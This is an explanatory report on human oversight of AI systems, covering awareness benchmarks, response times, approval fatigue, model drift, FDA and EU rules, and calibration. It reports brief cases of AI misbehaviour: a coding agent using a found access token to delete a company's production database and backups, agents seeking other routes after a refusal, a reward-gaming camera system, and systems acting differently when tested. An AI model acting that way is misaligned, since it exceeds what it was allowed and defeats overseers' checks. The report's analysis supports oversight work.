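The level also depends on where the assessors draw the system's boundary. Tukarić and colleagues left the controllers outside it and note that including them could change the result. They also judged each requirement by whichever sub-system met it best, arguing that specialised parts are common in both biology and technology. This is reasonable if the specialised part does the job for the whole system, but an aircraft can still be in danger if the best part works and a weaker one passes it a wrong altitude. The weak condition is the most useful result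 for an overseer because it shows that the inputs need checking, whereas the level of 5 would probably reassure them too much.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose evaluating a system's awareness along several dimensions, relative to the domain it works in. They use "awareness" to mean practical abilities to process, store and use information towards a goal, whether or not the system is conscious. They point out that assessors have to choose the right scale, because tests of a single drone reveal little about a swarm. Similarly, if a retailer tests its language model without the order database, the results reveal little about how the two work together.

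### Humanity's First Exam

A more direct approach is to give a system situations and check whether it interprets them correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four closely related versions of one simple task, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They tested 18 current models, running each question six times.

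They measured single-try accuracy, the usual score, and a much stricter consistent accuracy. The latter is the chance that a model is right in four runs of all four versions, or 16 times out of 16. If *c* is the number of correct answers in six runs of one question, the score for a family is:

> consistent accuracy = product, over the four questions, of C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of the correct answers, and C(6, 4), which is 15, is the number of ways to pick any four of the six. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy on the family is 23/24, or about 96%, but its consistent accuracy is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or about 33%.

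The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the consistent measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The single-try score is a fair guide to the workload in an office that reads every draft, but the consistent measure is more relevant to one that sends thousands of letters a month unread.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. They repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. More reasoning did little to help with vision. When the testers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistent accuracy fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A model may therefore miscount the remaining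 doses when a customer sends a photo of two overlapping strips of tablets.

The scores don't give an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The breakdown of causes is also approximate because it comes from an AI judge, although a second judge assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. A single person working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

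### Why better understanding cuts both ways

A system that understands its surroundings better makes fewer errors, but its remaining errors tend to occur in unusual cases. According to TR 5469, one reason is that learning from more and more observations can overemphasise common data, so that the system overlooks extreme but critical conditions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect on an overseer. Of 10,000 letters, 200 are unusual. The retailer's old model gets 4% of the ordinary letters and 20% of the unusual ones wrong, and its new model cuts those rates to 0.1% and 15%. An employee notices 90% of the errors on ordinary letters but only 40% of those on unusual ones.

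| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary letters | 392 | 10 |
| Errors in unusual letters | 40 | 30 |
| Share of all errors the employee notices | 85% | about 52% |
| Errors the employee misses | 63 | 19 |

The customers are better off with the new model, which leads to 19 missed errors instead of 63. But the employee now notices only about half of the errors, despite being as careful as before. If the retailer still assumes the employee notices 85%, and gives the model more permissions because of its good record, the retailer may take on more risk than it realises.

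*Humanity's First Exam* contains some evidence of this concentration. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers across four runs on about 31% of questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure was 0.4%, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Such errors are easier to find in advance, because one test is enough if somebody thinks of the right question. Once the model is in use, though, running it again only repeats the mistake. A second model may not help much either. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three.

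People have trouble guessing where these errors will be. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64), so models tended to do worse where people did better. People found object counting among the easiest tasks and were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. An employee could easily catch a wrong tablet count by looking at the photograph, but may see no reason to count after just watching the model work through a difficult dosage question correctly. Many of the errors are also small, and in about 40% of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Kelly and colleagues didn't test overseers, so it is unknown how many of these errors an employee would miss.

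If a system models its surroundings well enough to tell a test from real use, its test results are weaker evidence, because it may behave differently in the two.

### Limiting the domain, detecting exits and showing the picture

The simplest response is to limit the operating domain. Meertens and colleagues argue that systems built for specific domains are easier to explain, monitor and regulate, because their scope and the criteria for good performance are narrower. The retailer could leave delivery questions in the mailbox to the model and send every letter about a child's medicine to a pharmacist. A general-purpose language model has no such limit built in and will answer a question about a child's dose as fluently as one about a parcel, so the retailer has to add the limit itself, for instance with a filter on incoming letters.

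The filter must detect when a letter falls outside the domain. AISA has a simple version of this check, which shows how far each input to its conflict predictor deviates from the average in the training data. But checking values one at a time can miss unusual combinations. A patient aged seven and a dose of two tablets may both be common in the retailer's letters, but together they could be dangerous. The retailer also usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it would have to compare new letters with those it has tested.

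False alarms also add to employees' workload. Suppose the filter catches 90% of 200 letters outside the domain and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 inside it. Employees then receive 670 letters, of which only 180 needed their attention. The AAM/5C proposal requires enough capacity to handle the cases a system hands over, and a retailer that staffs for 200 letters won't have it.

Finally, overseers need to see how the system interprets the situation. The driver on black ice took over because they couldn't see the car's more accurate model of the road. Zacharias and colleagues report that many systems give operators too little information about the system's internal state. They recommend that a system indicate how far it is working within the limits of its competence and warn when a recommendation relies on stale data. In the mailbox, a line above each draft could read: "Asks about syrup with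 tablets. Other medicines: none on record. Stock figure: three days old." An employee can compare this with the letter in a few seconds, and "none on record" prompts them to ask the customer.

TR 5469 warns that too much information causes confusion, and that a system's account of its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. If the model has miscounted the tablets in a photograph, its summary will repeat the error, so the display should show the photograph next to the count.

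People can also give a system information it lacks. In an Air Force research system for directing several unmanned vehicles, the operator can enter facts such as the current visibility, and the software takes them into account in its plan. A pharmacist who knows about the other tablets could likewise add them to the customer's record, which would correct both the draft and the information the model uses for the next letter.

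## Responsiveness: how fast the system acts and how much time people have

How much time people have to stop a mistake depends on how fast the system acts and how soon the mistake does harm. For example, a pharmacist can correct a letter to a customer only until it is sent. If a model answers each customer within ten seconds, a pharmacist who knows about the customer's other tablets has at most ten seconds to stop a wrong answer.

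### Noticing, reacting and anticipating

A responsive system detects a change, reacts to it and, ideally, anticipates it. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a cough syrup at ten in the morning. A model that handles mail reacts to letters within seconds, but it doesn't detect the recall until the product database updates at midnight.

*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* scores responsiveness by comparing a robot's response time with the time its surroundings require. A score of at least 1 means the robot is fast enough. The required time can vary by region. By this measure, the mail model is easily fast enough for letters, because their writers can wait a day, but much too slow for recalls.

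A system that anticipates problems gives its overseers more time to respond. At 120 km/h, a car that recognises roadworks 300 metres ahead can warn its driver six seconds earlier than one that recognises them at 100 metres.

### The time condition

A person can prevent harm by intervening live only if:

> time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

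The time people have to act and the time they need both start when the error becomes visible. The time they need includes any delay before the intervention takes effect, such as the time a heavy machine takes to stop.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition of human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The time condition specifies what "adequate" means. Because the four times vary between people and situations, an overseer will meet the condition in some cases but not others. An average reaction time is therefore a poor basis for design, as research on drivers shows.

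### Handing a car back to its driver

Most carmakers use the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering association. At Level 3, the car drives itself under the conditions it is designed for, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. According to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), the driver then has to notice and interpret the request, look back at the road, choose an action, carry it out and stabilise the car.

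*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers of control between automated vehicles and drivers. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to take over to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. An analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, covered in the review, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

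Some drivers need much longer than average to take control, so a car that allowed only the average time would leave many drivers without enough. Drivers also take longer in heavy traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Simulator results may not carry over to the road, since 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds.

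A driver can turn the wheel quickly and still manoeuvre clumsily, so the first input doesn't show that the driver is in control. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time a car should allow into the takeover time and a buffer. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds in total. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but one study found that drivers given that long still understood the situation poorly.

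Allowing more time helps only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest adjusting the time to the driver and the traffic, which requires the car to predict how long the driver will take. They call this approach promising but say it needs more research.

A Level 3 driver also has help with the first step, because the car alerts them when they need to take over. If the car doesn't detect a situation it can't handle, the driver has to notice the danger without an alert, possibly after a long, dull stretch that has made them sleepy.

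### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its share orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the function that counted completed trades and had not retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers had their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

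Knight's staff had far more time than a driver does, but they had trouble at every step:

- **Noticing.** An internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff did see large positions building up at the opening.
- **Understanding.** The positions were in an account that mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, and its reports were late and inaccurate because of the volume.
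- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while it kept trading.
- **Acting.** In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. This activated the old function there too.

The loss grew for as long as the program ran, at an average of about $10 million a minute, so a faster response would have reduced it but not prevented it.

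The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these positions built up at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. No person could have responded in that time, but a simple program that compared the total with the limit could have. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

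### The arithmetic of approvals

Slow systems can also outrun people if there are enough of them. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent asks for three approvals an hour, and a person needs one minute to check each request:

> 200 agents × 3 requests × 1 minute = 600 minutes of checking per hour

Ten people would have to spend all their time handling requests, with none left for breaks or difficult cases. Because requests don't arrive evenly, a queue would form that they could never reliably clear. If the agents pause while they wait, the company loses some of the speed it wanted from them. If the agents carry on, the wait adds to the time before anyone notices an error.

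The company could cut its reviewers to two or three by allowing 15 seconds per request. At about that pace, many participants in the grading study by Faas and colleagues found checking everything ineffective.

A study of programmers suggests how a growing workload affects reviewers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same months.

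Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely approved more changes because they had longer queues and inspected each change less. But the study had no measure of code quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more.

### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't agree to everything. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone isn't evidence that people are careless.

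Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, since it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, the gap is very large. Willison, a software blogger, agrees that the check is better than constant requests but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

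*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. The sample wasn't representative, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

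Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give users enough information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do to their files. Managers should be careful about treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

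People who stop approving each action may still supervise the system by interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). They may not always interrupt in time, however, because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

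### Whether people can supervise systems faster than themselves

Liu and Xu argue that direct supervision becomes impossible because autonomous systems act too fast for people to react, and their decisions are often hard to understand. The trading case supports this for live intervention, and Anthropic's test shows that approving every action is a weak safeguard even when the system waits for approval. But people can also make some decisions before the system acts, or keep its actions reversible. There are several ways to do this, each with drawbacks.

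The simplest way to give people more time is to slow the system down. A car that halves its speed takes twice as long to reach the roadworks, although it may surprise the drivers behind it. The retailer could hold every letter for ten minutes. This does little harm when the question is about a delivery, but a customer who has just taken the wrong tablets may need the answer immediately. A broker that slowed all its orders would lose business to faster brokers.

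An owner can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum refund or a list of commands an agent may run. People can think these through without time pressure, but they have to foresee the situation. Knight had a limit on the price of orders, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 that caused the loss. A permission that was sensible when written may also be wrong in a later context, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one command may not prevent the result the owner wanted to avoid.

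Automatic cut-offs can stop the system within a fraction of a second of a measurement crossing a threshold. If the threshold is too low, they also stop it on unusually busy but harmless days, and if it is too high, much of the damage happens before the system stops. A cut-off can also leave work half finished, and someone still has to find the fault and decide when to restart.

Delaying only irreversible actions slows a system less than delaying every action. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted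 the data, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. An owner who notices a deletion the next morning now has plenty of time to undo it. However, data that someone wants to remove stays for two more days, and the delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion before it ends.

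Such delays might affect few actions. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Anthropic used its own model to classify them. If the same share applied to the 600 hourly requests above, about five an hour would need a person's attention. One reviewer could spend ten minutes on each, provided those five were identified correctly first.

Finally, people can review a sample of the system's work afterwards. This doesn't slow the system, but it can't prevent the errors it finds, and a small sample often misses rare ones. Suppose 30 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly letters are wrong and an employee reads 200 at random. Even an employee who recognises every error has only about a 45% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore suits frequent, repairable mistakes better than rare, serious ones.

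### Why a slow system can need more oversight

A system that is slow to detect a change can also need more oversight. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday. The system automatically quoted prices based on the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. A trader setting prices by hand would probably have seen that the prices didn't match the market.

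The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 describes a similar danger in a factory. A model uses readings from a distance sensor to calculate how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the worker has to stay further away, but the sensor's readings are the same as before, so the model still treats the old distance as safe.

Checking the system's output may not reveal this kind of failure. If the mail model answers 20 letters an hour about the recalled syrup, it will send 280 letters recommending the syrup between ten in the morning and midnight. Each is well written and agrees with the database, so an employee who hasn't heard about the recall will approve it. The retailer needs someone to follow recall notices during the day, with the authority to stop letters about a product before the database is updated.

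## Adaptability: whether the system's behaviour changes in use

Adaptability is the extent to which a system's behaviour changes in use, through learning, memory or updates. For example, once the product database records the recall at midnight, the mail model answers letters about the syrup differently, although nobody has changed the model. EU law has a narrower term, "adaptiveness", which *Recital 12* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act explains as self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. That excludes a new version installed by the supplier. Overseers need the wider definition because a wrong answer about a dose is just as dangerous when an update causes it.

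### Five ways behaviour can change

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On these definitions, a supplier can truthfully say that the model is the same as last month even if the system now behaves differently.

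| Change | Who decides it | Whether an overseer would see it |
|---|---|---|
| New context within a session | Whoever writes the text the model reads | Yes, by reading the whole exchange |
| Memory kept between sessions | Often the system, within the owner's settings | Only with access to the stored notes |
| Retraining on new data | The supplier or the owner | Only from a notice or from tests |
| Replacement of the model | The supplier | From the version number, if the supplier gives one |
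| Modification by the system itself | The system, within its permissions | From a log that the system can't edit |

Context is the mildest kind of adaptation, since its effect usually ends with the session. If a customer mentions being a nurse, the model may write more technically for the rest of the exchange. With memory, the effect can appear months later. Suppose the model stores the note "prefers short answers" after a letter about a parcel, and then leaves a warning out of a letter about tablets. An employee who reads the second letter sees that it is short but doesn't know why.

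Retraining or replacing a model affects every customer at once. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank job applicants. The vendor swaps the general-purpose model inside it for a newer one, and the program's accuracy changes significantly. The retailer's staff can also change the results without new code or data, by lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist.

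A system that modifies itself might rewrite its own instructions or learn continuously from a reward. Learning from a reward can go wrong. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system may learn to follow people with its sensors to raise its score, and miss critical events elsewhere. One countermeasure is an independent system that checks whether the reward was deserved. Systems that change their own goals raise further problems, which are covered under planning and persistence.

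### Why a change undermines earlier approval

Test results are evidence about the version tested. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier safety checks as the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers rigorously tested. This applies even if each change improves the system on average.

Suppose the retailer tests its mail model on 500 letters in January and finds 15 wrong answers. The supplier replaces the model in March, and the new one also gets 15 wrong, but the old one answered 12 of those correctly. The error rate is still 3%, so the retailer has to compare the two models' answers letter by letter to notice the change. The pharmacist has learned to check letters about children's doses most carefully because the old model was weak on them, but the new model's mistakes are mostly about pregnancy. The pharmacist's experience with the old model is no longer a good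 guide to which letters need the most care.

### Data drift and concept drift

A frozen system can also get worse, because its surroundings change. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift.

**Data drift** occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from its training data and its performance suffers. In the mailbox, this might happen if the training letters came from summer and more letters about coughs and fevers arrive in winter. In a factory, it might happen when an engineer replaces a sensor with one that has a different voltage offset. Some data drift is really a mistake in development, such as choosing training data that never resembled actual use.

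**Concept drift** means that the right output for the same input changes. If a manufacturer lowers the maximum dose of a syrup, the same letter about that syrup needs a different answer than it did last year. The factory machine that sped up while its distance sensor's readings stayed the same was another example.

TR 5469 is slightly inconsistent about concept drift. It says that drift comes with a change in the distribution of inputs, but the inputs in its factory example stay the same. The example is the better guide for overseers. A monitor that compares incoming letters with the training letters can detect a rise in letters about coughs, but it can't detect a new maximum dose, because customers keep asking the same question.

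When data drift occurs and retraining isn't feasible, engineers can build a model that estimates a correction, for instance to offset a new sensor's readings. For concept drift, they often retrain on a selection of the data or give some examples more weight. Retraining brings back the earlier problem that the system in use is no longer the one somebody approved. TR 5469 notes that the owner must also know when an update is safe to install and be able to detect one that failed.

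### How a drift detector works

One way to detect both kinds of drift is to watch the error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method in 2004 in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After each case, the detector updates the error rate so far, *p*, and its standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much *p* would vary by chance. After *i* cases:

> s = √(p × (1 − p) / i)

While the surroundings stay the same, *p* should fall or level off as the model learns. The detector records the values of *p* and *s* at the point where their sum was lowest, and compares every later sum with them:

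> warning: p + s ≥ minimum p + 2 × minimum s
>
> drift: p + s ≥ minimum p + 3 × minimum s

Suppose the mail model reaches its minimum after 1,000 letters, with an error rate of 5%. Then *s* is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69%. The detector warns when *p* + *s* reaches 6.38% and signals drift at 7.07%.

If the true error rate then jumps to 15% and the errors come at an even pace, the warning follows after about 73 more letters and the drift signal after about 157. The method then trains a new model using only the cases since the warning, here about 85 letters. If the error rate falls again after a warning, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

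The detector's speed depends on how long its record is, because *p* averages over the whole record:

| Letters behind the 5% minimum | Drift signal if errors rise to 15% | Drift signal if errors rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | After about 157 letters | Never |
| 10,000 | After about 450 letters | After about 9,700 letters |

On these assumptions, a permanent rise to 6% doesn't even trigger a warning with the shorter record. At 10,000 letters a month, that would mean 100 extra wrong letters every month. The longer record reveals the small rise but takes nearly three times as long to signal the large one.

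Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets, mostly with abrupt changes, using three kinds of learning program. On one dataset, the method cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. It helped a perceptron, a much simpler program, far less, and on three of the eight datasets the perceptron did slightly worse with it. The method raised no false alarm on census data that all came from one point in time, but one dataset is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

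The method assumes that the right answer becomes known soon after each decision, but in many deployments it does not. A program that predicts electricity prices gets this feedback because the real price soon appears. The retailer may never learn that a letter about two medicines was wrong, and if it counts only complaints, the detector measures how often customers complain rather than how often the letters are wrong.

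The retailer could pay a pharmacist to check 200 random letters a month. Building up a record of 1,000 letters would then take five months. If the error rate jumped to 15%, checking the 157 letters needed for a drift signal would take more than three weeks. By then the model would have sent about 7,850 letters, nearly 1,200 of them wrong.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that approved only fixed products would have to review each significant improvement separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, offers manufacturers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for devices that use AI. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in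 August 2025. In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff stress that the plans are optional.

A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application if it follows the agreed method.

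The FDA guidance includes a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. A retrained version that passes the agreed tests can go straight into use. In another scenario, the manufacturer finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability.

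Comparing each update with the original device limits the total decline in performance. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If each update only had to stay within two points of the previous version, five updates could lower detection to 85%. If each must stay within two points of the original, detection can't fall below 93%, however many updates there are.

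Manufacturers also have to specify whether people or the software itself will install the changes. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it acknowledges that these add complexity and suggests clear limits on how far they can go. Manufacturers can also choose whether all devices change in the same way. In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings to suit patients at particular sites. This may well help those patients, but two hospitals then have devices with the same name that behave differently. A nurse who moves from one hospital to the other can't assume that the device will behave as it did before.

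The practical parts of a plan may be the most useful to people using the device. The guidance includes questions about how users will hear about an update, whether they can decline it, and whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version. Another question is how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses that aren't serious enough to count as adverse events. Without that tracking, an update could make the device slightly worse for thousands of patients, and the accident reports wouldn't show it.

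### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring and medicine. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. According to *Recital 128*, a system counts as new and needs another assessment if its intended purpose changes or if another change may affect its compliance. Changes in a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

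Schnurr adds that the learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. If the retailer retrains the program that ranks job applicants every year on the latest twelve months of applications, the program's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether this needs a new assessment depends largely on what the first one anticipated. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the question. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

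Providers can avoid later assessments by describing future changes broadly in the first one, but a broad description gives overseers less information about what to expect. For example, "periodic retraining to maintain performance" would cover almost any change. The FDA tries to prevent such broad descriptions by recommending that manufacturers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

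When a product needs a new assessment, general EU product guidance lets the manufacturer skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. This guidance is harder to apply to a retrained neural network than to a machine with a new guard, because training can alter parameters throughout the model, and the provider may have to repeat the tests to find out what the change affected.

The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Article 15* in the Commission's edition requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. In the hiring program, a loop could start if the program wrongly gave low scores to people with career breaks, so that the retailer hired few of them. The next year's training data would then contain few successful employees with career breaks, and the program would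 score such applicants even lower. The error rate among the people hired may look excellent throughout, because the retailer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. To break the loop, the retailer could interview some low-scoring applicants at random, though this would mean conducting more interviews.

Advance approval also works less well when systems depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Under an approved plan, the first program's supplier recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the ward program's supplier tested its program with the old scores. Suppose the ward program sets tighter alarms for patients who score above 20%, and a patient who used to score 22% now scores 18%. The patient gets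 looser alarms, although the ward program hasn't changed and the update to the first program was an improvement. Neither supplier's plan has to cover this, so the hospital would need to test the two programs together.

### Freezing the system or letting it adapt

These complications may lead an owner to freeze the system. Test results then stay valid for longer, but the system repeats its errors. If the mail model gives an outdated dose, it will give that dose to every customer who asks until someone changes the system. A model that learns from the pharmacist's corrections could stop making the error after the first few.

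Gama and colleagues provide some evidence for adapting, from records of an Australian electricity market between 1996 and 1998. A program predicted whether prices would be above or below their recent average. For the final week, it got 23.5% of its predictions wrong when trained on all earlier data and 19.9% wrong when it used the drift detector to discard old data. Training on only the last year gave 24.7%, so simply using recent data would have made things worse. For the final day, the detector cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.4%, but a day has only 48 records, so the number of errors fell from nine to five.

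These predictions had a clear right answer that soon became known. But in the mailbox, the model would learn from whatever the pharmacist happened to correct, including any corrections that were wrong. It might also learn from drafts the pharmacist left unedited, if the system counted them all as good.

An owner that allows a system to adapt therefore has to re-test it regularly as part of oversight, and the amount of work depends on how often the system changes. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to judge each of 500 test letters, one round takes almost 17 hours. The retailer could manage this after a yearly replacement, but if the system were retrained weekly, testing would take about two working days every week. The retailer could test fewer letters each time, but would then miss smaller changes.

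If the retailer tests every three months and the supplier replaces the model the day after a test, the retailer could send about 30,000 letters from an untested version. Testing whenever the version number changes avoids this, as long as the supplier announces new versions and lets customers keep the old one until they finish testing. Memory has no version number and may change with every letter, so the retailer has to either test the system on a schedule or clear the memory regularly, and clearing it also erases anything useful.

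The test letters also need to be kept up to date. If the approved answer to one of them still recommends the recalled syrup, the test will mark a model wrong if it has learned about the recall and right if it hasn't.

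## Self-assessment: whether the system knows when it is likely to be wrong

A test on 500 letters tells the retailer roughly how many of next month's letters will be wrong, but not which ones. If the model could pick out the doubtful letters itself, the pharmacist could read those and leave the rest. Self-assessment covers three abilities that don't always go together:

- **Estimating the chance of an error.** The model attaches a number to a draft, such as a 4% chance that the answer is wrong.
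- **Checking finished work against a goal.** The model compares the draft with what the letter called for, for instance whether it answers both of the customer's questions and gives the dose from the leaflet.
- **Stopping to ask.** The model asks the customer for a missing fact, or hands the letter to the pharmacist, which is called deferral.

A model can estimate a 40% chance of error in a letter and still send it if nobody has set up the mail server to act on that estimate. It can also check a draft carefully but use the wrong leaflet. A model that often asks for help may be asking about parcels while answering questions about children's doses without help.

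### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A single letter can't show this, because it turns out either right or wrong. Assessors therefore group many answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

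> ECE = sum over all groups of: share of answers in the group × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the model writes 1,000 letters. It is 99% confident in 800 of them, and 97% of those are right. It is 80% confident in the other 200, and 75% of those are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026.

Another measure, the Brier score, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the system reports *c*, the expected score is:

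> p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

A lower score is better. Reporting a different number doesn't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *c* equals *p*. Exaggerating confidence or doubt doesn't improve the expected score, so developers can also use the score to train a model to report honest estimates.

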